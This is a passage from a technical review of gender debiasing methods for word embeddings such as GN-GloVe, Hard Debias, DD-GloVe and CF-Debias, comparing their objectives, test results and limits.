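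Wang and colleagues wrote the names in lower case because they took the vectors to be uncased. That assumption contradicts the note on case in *gn_glove*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues' page of code and data, but the released vocabulary does seem to be mostly lower case, judging by Gonen and Goldberg's word count. Their filters removed only 2,302 of the 50,000 most frequent words, and a case-sensitive list from Wikipedia should contain far more capitalised words than that. If the vocabulary is lower case, the word lists do cover "Mother" at the start of a sentence.

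### Repeating the tests with and without w(g)

Since w(g) stores stereotypes on purpose, a fair test of the neutralised coordinates has to leave it out. Wang and colleagues ran the clustering test both ways, and Dawkins ran both the clustering and the classifier tests on w(a) alone. The figures are percentages of words matched with their original label:

| | GloVe | GN-GloVe | GN-GloVe(w_a) | Hard-GloVe |
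|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, clustering 200 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 59.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, clustering 1,000 words | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 62.1 |
| Wang and colleagues, clustering 2,000 words | 100.0 | 99.9 | 88.5 | 68.1 |
| Dawkins, clustering 1,500 words | 99.8 | – | 85.3 | 79.0 |
| Dawkins, linear classifier | 100 | – | 99.1 | 92.5 |
| Dawkins, curved-boundary classifier | 100 | – | 99.4 | 94.6 |

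Wang and colleagues label their tests by the number of words per gender, so their "top 500" test has 1,000 words, as many as Gonen and Goldberg's.

With w(g) included, clustering is almost perfect at every size. Gonen and Goldberg probably dropped w(g), because their 85.6% is well below that and close to Dawkins's 85.3%. This is not certain, because Wang and colleagues got 99.7% for the same number of words with w(g) dropped.

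Such a large difference on the same released vectors shows how unstable the clustering test is. Part of the difference may come from the choice of words. Wang and colleagues ranked words by cosine with a direction computed from ten word pairs, while Gonen and Goldberg used the projection on "he" minus "she". K-means also starts from random positions, so it can produce different clusters from run to run. Hard-GloVe's results vary too, from 62.1% for 1,000 words in one study to 79.0% for 1,500 in the other.

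The classifier results are more consistent. In both studies, classifiers recovered the gender of at least 96% of the words from GN-GloVe. A linear classifier did nearly as well as one with curved boundaries, so most of the information lies along straight directions, where simple methods can find it. Hard-GloVe reveals less than GN-GloVe(w_a) in every row of the table, but a classifier still recovers more than 90% of the labels.

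### Neighbours that owe their closeness to gender

Kumar and colleagues designed a score for the same problem, the Gender-based Illicit Proximity Estimate (GIPE). It uses a formula from the 2016 Hard Debias paper for the share of two words' similarity that comes from gender. Take two vectors w and v of length 1, remove their gender components, and let c be the cosine of what remains. Then

β = (w·v − c) / (w·v)

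If a similarity of 0.50 drops to 0.45 without the gender components, β is 0.1.

For each neutral word, the program finds its 100 nearest neighbours and calculates the share with a β above a threshold. GIPE is a weighted average of these shares. A word counts for up to twice as much if it is itself an above-threshold neighbour of many other words.

With a threshold of 0.05, GIPE was 0.038 for GloVe, 0.052 for GN-GloVe and 0.015 for Hard-GloVe. This means that about 4 in 100 neighbours in GloVe and 5 in 100 in GN-GloVe exceeded the threshold. GN-GloVe also scored higher than GloVe with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.07, so at face value it made the problem slightly worse.

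But Kumar and colleagues computed β from the original GloVe vectors even when scoring debiased ones. They had some reason to, because Hard Debias sets the gender components of neutral words to zero, so β computed from its vectors would be zero for every pair it treats. Because β comes from GloVe, the score for GN-GloVe counts neighbours whose similarity in GloVe came partly from gender, and doesn't measure how much gender contributes to their similarity in GN-GloVe.

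Computing β from the original GloVe vectors can raise the score of any retrained model. Suppose that two words each have a gender component of 0.15 in GloVe. If their similarity there is 0.50, β is 0.023, which is below the threshold of 0.05. If their similarity is 0.25, β is 0.069. Hard Debias leaves most neighbours in place, but GN-GloVe trains every vector again and can bring together words that were less similar in GloVe. Because β is divided by the GloVe similarity, some of these new pairs will exceed the threshold only because that similarity was low. Kumar and colleagues do not report a second run of ordinary GloVe from different random values, scored with β from the first, which would show how large this effect is.

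They also appear to have kept w(g), since they describe using the released vectors and mention no changes. Dawkins dropped it and got 0.1173 for GN-GloVe(w_a) and 0.1153 for GloVe. With a threshold of 0.03, Kumar and colleagues got a matching 0.115 for GloVe but 0.142 for GN-GloVe. Nearly all of the increase therefore seems to come from the reserved coordinate. Without it, GN-GloVe scores about the same as GloVe, which agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that neighbourhoods hardly changed.

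### Whether recoverable gender affects applications

Gonen and Goldberg worry more about links among neutral words than about links between those words and "he" or "she". They give the example of a résumé classifier trained on past decisions that favoured men. In the invented example above, such a classifier could rely on the second coordinate to prefer people whose résumés resemble a carpenter's, even if the first coordinate were set to zero. The risk is plausible, but Gonen and Goldberg did not build the classifier, so their experiments show only that the information is available.

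Dawkins's SoWinoBias sentences come closer to testing how much gender can be recovered from the neutralised coordinates, because they contain no gendered words. They combine 16 stereotypically female occupations, 16 stereotypically male ones and 32 adjectives that writers apply more often to women, half positive ("lovely") and half negative ("hysterical"). Each sentence offers two occupations to choose from, so random guessing would be right half the time.

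Dawkins first measured the adjectives' associations with other words, using a version of WEAT that has one set of target words. In GloVe, their average cosine with words like "she" and "mother" was 0.069 higher than with words like "he" and "father". In GN-GloVe(w_a) the difference was −0.002, indistinguishable from zero. But the adjectives were closer to the female occupations than to the male ones in both, by 0.064 in GloVe and 0.066 in GN-GloVe(w_a). J_E had removed their direct link to gendered words but did not weaken their indirect link through other neutral words.

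The coreference results fit this pattern, since GN-GloVe(w_a) did not reduce the SoWinoBias gap. But if recoverable gender were the cause of the gap, methods that remove more of it should leave a smaller one. Dawkins also tested RAN-GloVe, which is GloVe treated with Kumar and colleagues' RAN-Debias, and INLP-GloVe. INLP repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict gender and removes the direction the classifier uses.

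| | Linear classifier accuracy (%) | SoWinoBias gap | Gap with gender-swapped training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 100 | 17.4 | 6.4 |
| Hard-GloVe | 92.5 | 14.3 | 27.0 |
| GN-GloVe(w_a) | 99.1 | 18.3 | 2.4 |
| RAN-GloVe | 95.3 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| INLP-GloVe | 52.9 | 22.4 | 8.3 |

INLP reduced linear recovery of gender almost to chance, yet it had the largest gap of the five between accuracy on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences. GN-GloVe(w_a) with gender-swapped training data had the smallest gap, although a classifier can recover gender from those vectors almost perfectly. The gap narrowed because accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences rose from 49.7 to 69.7%, while accuracy on stereotypical ones rose less, from 68.0 to 72.1%.

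One explanation is that a system uses gender-related coordinates only when they help with its training task. Swapping the genders in the training text makes those coordinates less useful, even though the gender information stays in the vectors. But this doesn't explain why the same training data made the gap larger with Hard-GloVe.

Dawkins concludes that the practical motivation for removing recoverable gender is "unknown". The experiment supports that conclusion, but it does not show that the recoverable gender is harmless. The coreference system also used untreated ELMo vectors, so it could have learned stereotypes from them even when the static vectors contained little gender. The sentences all follow one template, and Dawkins reports one result per system. A résumé classifier trained on biased decisions would be a different case, because the gender-related coordinates would help it predict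 those decisions.

### Whether measurements on vectors predict behaviour

Researchers often treat a lower WEAT score as a sign that applications will be fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this assumption in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They raised or lowered the bias of word2vec and fastText vectors, either by removing some stereotypical or anti-stereotypical sentences from the training corpus or by moving chosen words together or apart in the finished vectors. They then compared each version's WEAT score with the bias of a system that used the vectors, either for coreference in English or for detecting hate speech in English or Spanish.

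No relationship held across all the conditions. The clearest was a moderate positive correlation for coreference with word2vec, but it was absent with fastText. Some of the hate-speech experiments had negative correlations.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left GN-GloVe out of their study because Gonen and Goldberg's results led them to expect "superficial bias changes in WEAT without changing downstream bias". Wang and colleagues found nearly the opposite for GN-GloVe. The WEAT effect sizes stayed about the same or rose, while the WinoBias gap shrank. The prediction was wrong, but the mismatch between WEAT and WinoBias supports the main conclusion of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, that WEAT poorly predicts how an application will behave.

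The choice of words explains part of the mismatch. Taisei Katô and Yusuke Miyao pointed out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that the earlier study had compared, for example, associations with school subjects to errors about occupations. They made 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias and measured WEAT with the occupations and pronouns from WinoBias. WEAT's correlation with the WinoBias gap was then between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the standard WEAT lists.

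These high correlations are a best case, because Katô and Miyao had also used expanded versions of the WinoBias lists to vary the bias in the vectors. A gap of about 10 points in F1 remained even when the vectors had a WEAT score of zero. For hate speech, matching the words helped little, and the correlations for gender bias never exceeded 0.33.

GN-GloVe's results are easier to understand when the bias measure matches the application. The loss term J_E weakens the links between occupations and pronouns that WinoBias tests, but not those between occupations and adjectives that SoWinoBias tests.

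Researchers have had the same difficulty with language models. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a measure of gender in a model's representations correlated strongly with the model's behaviour when computed on one dataset, but hardly at all (r² = 0.025) when computed on another. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes later evidence as mixed, with weak correlations in some studies of models that had further training and stronger ones in some studies of prompting and summarization.

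*Bias after Prompting* (2025) attributes some of the conflict to inconsistent measures and uses the same measure before and after prompting. In the model Llama 3 8B, occupations leaned towards the same gender both times, but the lean was weaker after prompting for all but two occupations. However, *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) notes that a model's score on such a measure can change while its behaviour stays the same.

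This may be because tests of representations use unusually clear examples. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that linear tests for bias scored a perfect 1.0 on counterfactual examples but only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text (0.5 is chance).

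## Why the method needs a corpus and cannot be run on existing vectors

Many people who use GloVe download pretrained vectors. They cannot apply GN-GloVe to these vectors because the main term of its objective, J_G, is a sum over co-occurrence counts, which the downloaded file does not contain. They can instead rotate the vectors until the gender direction lies along a single coordinate, which they can then keep or drop. Rotation does not make the other changes that training makes.

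### What training needs and what a vector file contains

For each pair of words, J_G depends on the count X_ij, the vectors w_i and w̃_j, and the two bias terms. Pennington and colleagues supply four programs to run in order. The first lists the vocabulary, the next two build the table of counts and shuffle it, and the last, glove, trains the vectors on the shuffled counts.

Stanford NLP, the research group that distributes GloVe, lists nine downloads of trained vectors, none of which include counts. A typical file has 400,000 words with 300 numbers each, and each word's vector is the sum of its centre and context vectors. The trained model had 602 numbers per word (300 for each of the two vectors, plus two bias terms), or about 241 million in all, while the file contains 120 million. If the downloads don't meet a user's needs, Stanford NLP suggests training new vectors on the user's own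 corpus.

Nobody can recover the two vectors from their sum. Suppose that two words both have the value 2 in some coordinate of the file. If each 2 was 1 + 1, that coordinate contributed 1 × 1 = 1 to the product w_i·w̃_j. If each was 2 + 0, it contributed 2 × 0 = 0. The published vectors are the same in both cases, but the fit to the counts is different. In general, if u = w + w̃ is the published vector,

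u_i·u_j = w_i·w̃_j + w̃_i·w_j + w_i·w_j + w̃_i·w̃_j

and J_G fits only the first two of these products to the counts.

Some files contain only the centre vectors. Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024) use only these vectors in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings* and point out that adding the context vectors does not always improve results. With such a file, there is no need to separate the centre vectors from a sum, but the file still lacks the context vectors, the bias terms and the counts.

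Even the complete model would not be enough to reconstruct the counts. It gives an estimate of log X_ij for every pair of words, including pairs that never occurred together, and does not record which pairs those are. A vocabulary of 400,000 words has 160 billion pairs. If 95% of them never occurred together, 8 billion nonzero counts remain, about 33 times the number of parameters in the model.

A program could use the model's estimates in place of the real counts, but it would then no longer be training on a corpus. J_G would be lowest at the old vectors, so it would only penalise departures from them. This is a sensible aim for a post-processing method, and the autoencoder methods in the next section have a similar term.

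### What happens without J_G

J_D and J_E contain no counts, so a program could compute both from a vector file and the word lists. But minimising them alone would not produce GN-GloVe vectors. The last coordinate has no special meaning in ordinary GloVe. J_D would push the seed words to its two ends, and J_E would remove the gender component from the other 299 coordinates of the neutral words. Only J_G acts on the w(g) of a neutral word, so without it "nurse" would lose its female lean in w(a) and not gain one in w(g). The result would be much like Hard Debias, with artificial values added for the seed words.

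A formula from Vallebueno and colleagues makes it possible to see how the counts move gender between coordinates. They hold the context vectors and bias terms fixed at their best values. J_G then splits into a separate least-squares problem for each word, with the solution

w_i = A⁻¹r

A = Σ f(X_ij) w̃_j w̃_jᵀ

r = Σ f(X_ij) (log X_ij − b_i − b̃_j) w̃_j

Both sums run over the words j that occur near word i. A is a 300 by 300 table of numbers that records which coordinates tend to be large together in the neighbours' context vectors. The formula works only for words with at least 300 distinct neighbours, one for each coordinate.

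We can add J_E to this problem. Let v be v_g with a zero appended for the reserved coordinate, and let q = v·A⁻¹v. If v_g also stays fixed, the solution for a neutral word becomes

w_new = w_old − [λ_e (v·w_old) / (1 + λ_e q)] A⁻¹v

Hard Debias subtracts a multiple of the gender direction, whereas the change here is a multiple of A⁻¹v, which can be non-zero in the reserved coordinate.

Suppose, as an invented example, that word vectors have one ordinary coordinate and one reserved one. Let v = (1, 0) and let "nurse" start at (−0.30, 0). Let A have 2 on its diagonal and 1.2 elsewhere, so context words that lean male in one coordinate tend to lean male in the other. With λ_e = 0.8, the new vector is about (−0.18, −0.07), whereas a projection would give (0, 0). The ordinary coordinate has lost more than a third of its lean, and the reserved coordinate has taken up part of that loss.

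The formula also shows that c = 1/q in the earlier example, where "nurse" kept a share c/(c + 0.8) of its lean. Since c depends on the counts and the context vectors, someone who has only a vector file can't compute how far J_E would have moved a given word.

### A table instead of a function

GN-GloVe training produces a table with one row for each word in its vocabulary, not a rule that a user could apply to other vectors. Hard Debias has such a rule for neutral words, and it works for any vector in the same space, including one for a word added later.

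A user also cannot copy the change from one file to another. The difference between the GloVe and GN-GloVe vectors of "nurse" cannot be applied to a third file, because separately trained sets of vectors have unrelated axes. A user might be able to fit a matrix that converts ordinary vectors to GN-GloVe vectors, using the words that both files contain, and apply it to new words from the ordinary model. But a single matrix applies the same rule to every word, whereas J_E acts on "nurse" and not on "waitress". Converting vectors with such a matrix would be a new post-processing method that would need testing.

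### Rotating the gender direction into one coordinate

Someone who has only the file can still give gender a coordinate of its own. Let g be the gender direction, with length 1, and let e = (0, …, 0, 1) be the last axis. Set h = g − e and replace every vector w by

w′ = w − 2 [(h·w) / (h·h)] h

Strictly speaking this is a reflection, but it does what a rotation would do. It leaves every dot product unchanged and turns g into e. The last coordinate of w′ is therefore w·g, the gender component of the original vector:

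w′·e = w′·g′ = w·g

The calculation takes about 600 multiplications per word, or 240 million for a file of 400,000 words, which an ordinary computer can finish in seconds.

In two dimensions, let g = (0.6, 0.8), so that h = (0.6, −0.2). Let "nurse" be (0.2, −0.9) and "doctor" (0.7, 0.1). Then

| | Original | After the reflection | Original minus its projection on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | (0.2, −0.9) | (−0.7, −0.6) | (0.56, −0.42) |
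| doctor | (0.7, 0.1) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0.40, −0.30) |
| Dot product | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The last coordinate now shows that "nurse" leans female by 0.6 and "doctor" leans male by 0.5. Dropping it leaves −0.7 and −0.5, whose product is 0.35, the same as in the last column. This is true in any number of dimensions. Without the last coordinate, the dot product of two words u and v is

u·v − (u·g)(v·g) = (u − (u·g) g)·(v − (v·g) g)

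Lengths and cosines are computed from dot products, so they match too. Dropping the coordinate is therefore equivalent to subtracting the projection on g from every word vector, except that each vector has one fewer number.

Users of a rotated file can choose what to do with the last coordinate, which holds the gender component. Keeping it preserves the original vectors in every respect that matters. Dropping it removes the gender component from every word, including "he" and "she", as Ben Schmidt did in 2015. Setting it to zero for neutral words alone is the neutralising step of Hard Debias without the rescaling. So giving users the choice that Zhao and colleagues wanted doesn't require a new training method. Their objection that Hard Debias permanently removes gender information applies to how its results are usually published, and a publisher could meet it by rotating the vectors and leaving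 the last coordinate in the file.

### What the rotation cannot do

The rotation only expresses the existing vectors in new coordinates. The last coordinate contains only the component along g, and the other coordinates keep any gender information that lies in other directions. GN-GloVe could in principle do better, because training can adjust all the coordinates to fit J_G while also minimizing the other terms.

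The coreference results show little sign of such an advantage once the user drops w(g). Wang and colleagues removed the gender component from every word, which is almost the same as dropping the last coordinate of a rotated file. The gap on Type 1 WinoBias sentences was then about as small as with GN-GloVe(w_a).

GN-GloVe has an advantage when the user keeps all the coordinates. In the same study, the gap with the full GN-GloVe vectors was less than half that with ordinary GloVe. Rotating ordinary GloVe vectors without dropping any coordinates preserves all their information, and a neural coreference system can learn to undo the rotation, so there is no reason to expect the gap to shrink.

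SemBias also favours GN-GloVe, but less than the published scores suggest. Rotation leaves all cosines unchanged, so it would not improve GloVe's score by itself. But a user could then set the last coordinate to a large positive number for male seed words and a large negative one for female seed words. This would probably get nearly all of the 400 items with seed pairs right, without any training. A user cannot do this for gendered words that nobody has listed, but training can carry gender over to them through shared contexts. The evidence for this in SemBias is GN-GloVe's lead of seven items on the 40 with unseen pairs.

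### What is impossible and what is only expensive

Computing J_G and training GN-GloVe both require the table of co-occurrence counts, X, which a vector file does not contain. A user who has the counts does not need the text they came from, so a publisher could make training possible by releasing X alongside the vectors, though X would be far larger than the vectors. Otherwise, the user needs a corpus. Stanford NLP describes the counting as a single pass through the text, which can be slow for a large corpus but is necessary only once.

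The time this takes depends heavily on the corpus. For six billion words and a vocabulary of 400,000, Pennington and colleagues needed about 85 minutes to fill X on a single processor thread. Each training pass for vectors of 300 numbers then took 14 minutes on 32 cores. At 100 passes, the total is about a day on a machine from 2014. GN-GloVe's extra terms would add to this time.

The largest GloVe file comes from 840 billion words, 140 times as many. Pennington and colleagues estimated that the number of non-zero cells grows as the corpus size to the power 0.8, so this corpus would give about 52 times as many. A pass would then take about 12 hours on the same machine, and 100 passes about seven weeks. These figures are rough because the larger model also has a larger vocabulary. *Neutralizing Gender Bias in Word Embeddings with Latent Disentanglement and Counterfactual Generation* (Shin,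 Song and colleagues, 2020) calls learning new vectors from a large corpus "difficult and expensive". That is fair for the largest files but exaggerated for a corpus the size of Wikipedia.

Getting the original training text can be harder than paying for the computation. Carlson and colleagues report that nobody carefully documented the exact data and preprocessing behind the 2014 GloVe vectors. A user can train GN-GloVe on similar text, but the result will not be the gender-neutral counterpart of the 2014 vectors, because some of the differences between the two will come from the text.

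The 2024 vectors are better documented. Carlson and colleagues report that they used the Wikipedia copy from 20 July 2024. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so they combined it with two copies of Gigaword, a collection of newswire, to restore the balance. They also give the version of the program that split the text into words, the minimum word frequency of 20 and the number that fixes the random shuffling. Someone with access to both collections could closely reproduce those counts.

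A user with both a corpus and an old vector file could also start training from the old vectors instead of random ones. The missing context vectors are a smaller problem here, because the formula for w also works with the roles of word and context vectors reversed. If the word vectors are fixed, the counts determine the best context vectors and bias terms.

It would be better to append a new coordinate as the reserved one, leaving the old coordinates as they are, than to rotate the average gender difference onto the last axis. After such a rotation, J_E would start at zero, as explained earlier, and J_G would start near its minimum, so training would do little except push the seed words further apart. With an appended coordinate, J_E would have a gender component to remove and J_G would have an empty coordinate to use. The old vectors would probably also need shrinking first to fit within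 GN-GloVe's limits of −1 and 1.

### Released vectors and the cases they do not cover

People who do not want to train vectors can use the ones Zhao and colleagues released. The main set has 322,636 tokens. The later set has 142,527 and comes from what they describe only as "1-billion training data". They also provide ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same Wikipedia text, so later studies could compare the two fairly. Anyone with another corpus can run their training script on it after changing the file path.

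These vocabularies are smaller than those of the standard GloVe files, which contain 400,000 to 2.2 million words. A program that uses the largest file would lose at least 85% of its vocabulary by switching to the larger GN-GloVe set. Neither set can include a word as recent as "covid", which Carlson and colleagues give as a reason for training new GloVe vectors in 2024.

Zhao and colleagues list no version of GN-GloVe for word2vec or fastText. This left gaps in a comparison by Shin and colleagues, who tested debiasing methods on SemBias in English, Spanish and Korean. For English they used GloVe vectors covering the same 322,636 words as GN-GloVe. For Spanish and Korean they used fastText vectors and left out the methods "closely tied to GloVe". Their results table has no Spanish or Korean scores for GN-GloVe or for two of Kaneko and Bollegala's methods that start from GN-GloVe vectors.

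The obstacle was the type of vector, not the language. Escudé Font and Costa-jussà had trained GN-GloVe on Spanish text the year before, with word lists they adapted by hand. Shin and colleagues could have done the same, but then they would have been comparing methods that started from different vectors.

Hard Debias can run on any vector file, but that does not guarantee good results. In the same study, it lowered the share of definition pairs chosen from 71.0 to 41.8% in Spanish and from 80.4 to 41.4% in Korean. In English, Shin and colleagues found that it raised the share from 80.2 to 88.0%.

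### Applying the idea to other models

Zhao and colleagues write that their approach "is generic and can be incorporated with other word embedding models", but they tested only GloVe.

On paper the extension to word2vec looks easy. Its skip-gram version learns to predict the words around each word. Pennington and colleagues show that its loss, with repeated pairs grouped together, is

−Σ X_ij log Q_ij

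where Q_ij is the model's probability of finding word j near word i. That probability depends on the dot product w_i·w̃_j, as in GloVe, so one coordinate can again take over gender information from the others. J_D and J_E involve only the word vectors and could be added unchanged. The counts X_ij are still in the formula, however, so this version would need a corpus too.

The method would be harder to apply to fastText, which builds a word's vector from the vectors of shorter strings of letters. Pushing "countryman" towards the male end would also move the vectors of the strings it shares with the neutral word "country". But fastText can construct vectors for words absent from its training corpus, so a gender-neutral version would not be limited to a fixed table of words.

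Researchers have since used a similar idea in language models, confining a capability to chosen parameters during training so that they can delete it afterwards. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model from scratch. Wherever the next token was "California", they let the update pass through only one coordinate of several layers. "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also ended up aligned with that coordinate, although the researchers had not routed them. In another experiment, they added neurons to a small model, routed what it learned from stories about forests to those neurons, and deleted them after training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) applies the restriction to the parameters' own gradients, so that flagged text cannot update the rest of the model, and sets the reserved parameters to zero at the end. In *Modular Pretraining Enables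 Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues give each sensitive field, such as virology, a module that a developer can switch off. Anthropic, which collaborated on that work, calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in its production models. None of these methods needs a table of counts, so a developer could in principle use one while training an existing model further. But they control only where new updates go, so knowledge that had already spread through the old parameters would stay there. Cloud and colleagues cite evidence that such knowledge is difficult to remove afterwards, since models pruned to remove a concept can quickly relearn it. The safest way to confine a capability fully is therefore to start before the model has learned it, as GN-GloVe does with gender.

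### DD-GloVe and the case for training from scratch

A rotation achieves part of the same result in seconds, but An and colleagues argue that training from scratch offers something more. Their method, DD-GloVe, uses the average vector of the words in a definition as a neutral reference. In existing vectors, those words are themselves biased. An and colleagues found that in ordinary GloVe, the more an occupation leaned towards one gender, the more its definition did too (p = 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁸). A method that corrects finished vectors towards such definitions is therefore using a biased reference.

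Random starting vectors have no such bias, but they also have no meaning, and they acquire both during training, so a random start is not enough. The benefit depends on the extra loss terms correcting the vectors throughout training, before the stereotypes in the counts become established.

DD-GloVe has four losses, three of which appeared earlier: the reweighted GloVe loss, the penalty on a word's gender component, and the penalty on the part of a word's vector at right angles to its definition. The fourth pulls each word's vector towards the average for its definition, to add knowledge about meaning. Only the penalty on the gender component has much effect on gender bias. Without it, the WEAT effect size for careers and family was 1.76, about the same as GloVe's 1.74. With all four losses it was 1.25, and leaving out any one of the others gave between 1.22 and 1.39.

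That penalty resembles J_E, yet GN-GloVe's effect size in the same study was 1.80. One possible reason is that DD-GloVe penalises the size of the unwanted component rather than its square. A squared penalty weakens as the component shrinks, so some of the component always remains. A penalty on the size stays equally strong and can reduce the component to zero.

DD-GloVe also needs much less from its user than GN-GloVe's lists of more than 200 words for each gender. It starts from one pair, "she" and "he". For every word that has a definition, the program computes

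r(w) = cos(s(w), s(she)) − cos(s(w), s(he))

where s is the average vector of a definition. It ranks the words by r and takes about 30 from each end as seed words. The gender direction is the average vector of one group minus that of the other. For gender, the program searches for seed words once, at the start of training, and recalculates the direction from their current vectors in each pass. Random vectors with many coordinates are nearly at right angles to each other, so at that stage two definitions look similar mainly if they share words. In effect the search is a dictionary lookup.

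Most of the words it finds are sensible, such as "wife", "actress", "brother" and "widower", but it also finds "pilipinas" and "dona" for the female group and "yang" and "chicano" for the male one. The effect size depended on the starting pair. It was 1.25 with "she" and "he" and 1.69 with "woman" and "man". An and colleagues attribute the difference to definitions like "a human being of either sex" for "man".

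Their comparison includes two post-processing methods. One is Kaneko and Bollegala's dictionary-based debiasing. The other is Double-Hard Debias, in which Wang and colleagues remove a direction related to word frequency before applying Hard Debias. The clustering test uses the most gender-biased words in GloVe, and 0.5 is the score expected from guessing:

| | Trained on counts with extra losses | Clustering accuracy | WEAT effect size, careers and family | WinoBias gap |
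|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | – | 0.999 | 1.74 | 11.07 |
| Dictionary-based debiasing | no | 0.999 | 1.68 | 9.08 |
| Double-Hard Debias | no | 0.563 | 1.38 | 2.57 |
| GN-GloVe | yes | 0.998 | 1.80 | 3.89 |
| DD-GloVe | yes | 0.607 | 1.25 | 7.94 |

DD-GloVe scored 0.607 on clustering, compared with 0.998 for GN-GloVe, which shows that a method that trains on counts can break up most of the clusters GN-GloVe leaves in place. Double-Hard Debias scored 0.563 using only finished vectors, so the DD-GloVe result doesn't show that training is necessary. GN-GloVe and Double-Hard Debias also had smaller gaps than DD-GloVe on WinoBias, so no method in the table is best by every measure.

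DD-GloVe and dictionary-based debiasing both rely on definitions, and only DD-GloVe, which trains from scratch, moved the clustering score. This favours training from scratch, but the two methods differ in their losses as well as their starting vectors. Running DD-GloVe's losses twice on the same co-occurrence counts, once from random vectors and once from finished GloVe vectors, could separate these effects. An and colleagues do not report such a test.

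## Separating gender in vectors that are already trained

A method that starts from already trained vectors needs a substitute for J_G to preserve what the words mean. Most of the methods below do this by penalising changes to the original vectors. None of the methods depends on how the vectors were made, so they also work on word2vec and fastText vectors.

They face the same clustering and classifier tests as GN-GloVe, in which guessing would score about 50%.

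### The gender-preserving autoencoder

Kaneko and Bollegala's 2019 method uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder E turns a vector into a new list of numbers, and the decoder D is trained to turn that list back into the original vector. The method takes a file of word vectors and four word lists. The feminine and masculine lists come from GN-GloVe, and a list of 166 stereotyped occupations comes from the Hard Debias paper. For the fourth list, two annotators picked 1,031 gender-neutral words from the 3,000 most frequent words in English.

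Training minimises a weighted sum of four losses:

L = λ_f L_f + λ_m L_m + λ_g L_g + λ_r L_r

- L_f trains a small network to read the encoded vector E(w) and output 1 for feminine words and 0 for all others. The loss is the squared error.
- L_m does the same for masculine words.
- L_g = Σ (v_g·E(w))², summed over the neutral and stereotyped words. This is J_E applied to encoded vectors, and v_g again stays fixed during each epoch.
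- L_r = Σ ‖D(E(w)) − w‖², the reconstruction error, which takes over the role of J_G.

The printed formula for L_g has w where it should have E(w). If coded as printed, the term would be constant within each epoch and have no effect on training.

The output is an encoded vector for each word, again with 300 numbers. Gendered words should keep their gender and "nurse" should lose its association with women, but gender has no separate coordinate that a user could drop.

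L_r works against the removal of stereotypes. If the decoder could reconstruct the original vector for "nurse" perfectly, the encoded vector would still contain all the information in the original, including the female lean. In the published settings, L_r has a weight of 1 and the other three losses have weights of 0.0001. The losses are on different scales, so the ratio exaggerates the imbalance, but Kaneko and Bollegala found that raising the other weights made the reconstruction worse.

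With GloVe vectors, the method raised the share of definition pairs chosen on SemBias from 80.2% to 84.3%, or 18 more of the 440 items. An autoencoder trained with only the reconstruction loss reached 82.7%, so re-encoding the vectors accounted for 11 of those 18 items and the three gender losses for only 7.

The method can also run on top of GN-GloVe, where it raised the score from 97.7 to 98.4%. The gain is three items, all among the 40 with unseen pairs, because GN-GloVe already got the other 400 right. There is little evidence that the two methods work better together. In the coreference experiments of Wang and colleagues, the combination had a wider gap on Type 1 WinoBias sentences (15.0 points) than GN-GloVe alone (12.0).

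Kaneko and Bollegala's treated GN-GloVe vectors were best on five of the six gender-balanced similarity datasets, but their treated GloVe vectors scored below plain GloVe on five and equal to it on the sixth. These results only partly support their claim that their vectors performed best. The drop was larger when Shin and colleagues used the vectors to label parts of speech, where the F1 score fell by 2.9% relative to GloVe. Nearly all of this drop came from the autoencoder, since re-encoding without any gender losses lowered the score by about as much.

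The method fails the clustering test. In Wang and colleagues' results, clustering matched 100% of the words with their original gender at all three sizes, and at least 99.4% for the version that starts from GN-GloVe. This result is expected from an encoder that preserves nearly everything.

### CF-Debias: two parts and a midpoint

CF-Debias, by Shin and colleagues, is the closest counterpart to GN-GloVe. Its encoder turns each vector into 295 "semantic" numbers, z(s), and 5 gender numbers, z(g), much as GN-GloVe divides a vector into w(a) and w(g). It needs only pairs of gendered words, which it takes from GN-GloVe's lists, and treats every other word as neutral. Shin and colleagues used 143 of the 196 pairs for training and 53 for testing.

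The first stage of training separates the two parts, using four losses:

1. The two words of each pair, such as "waiter" and "waitress", should have the same z(s). The loss is the squared distance between them.
2. A classifier should be able to tell male from female words by z(g).
3. A third network tries to predict z(g) from z(s), and the encoder learns to make it fail.
4. The decoder should reconstruct the original vector from both parts together.

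The third loss uses gradient reversal. The gradient updates the predicting network in the usual direction, which improves its predictions. Before the gradient reaches the encoder, the program multiplies it by a negative number, so the same training step changes z(s) to make the predictions worse. If this works, z(s) ends up with little information about z(g).

This addresses the conflict in the gender-preserving autoencoder. The decoder receives both z(g) and z(s), so it can reconstruct a female lean even if z(s) contains no trace of it.

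The second stage creates a counterfactual version of each neutral word. A generator changes z(g) so that the classifier's output flips. If the classifier gave "nurse" a 0.2 on a scale where 1 is male, the new z(g) should get 0.8. Another loss keeps the change as small as possible. The decoder then produces one vector for "nurse" from the original z(g) and another from the changed one, and the published vector is their average. For gendered words, the published vector is the one decoded from the original z(g).

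Two variants add a loss that controls the difference between the two decoded vectors. The linear version, CF-Debias-LA, pushes this difference towards the average gender direction. The kernelised version, CF-Debias-KA, compares it with the differences within individual gendered pairs, using a non-linear measure of similarity.

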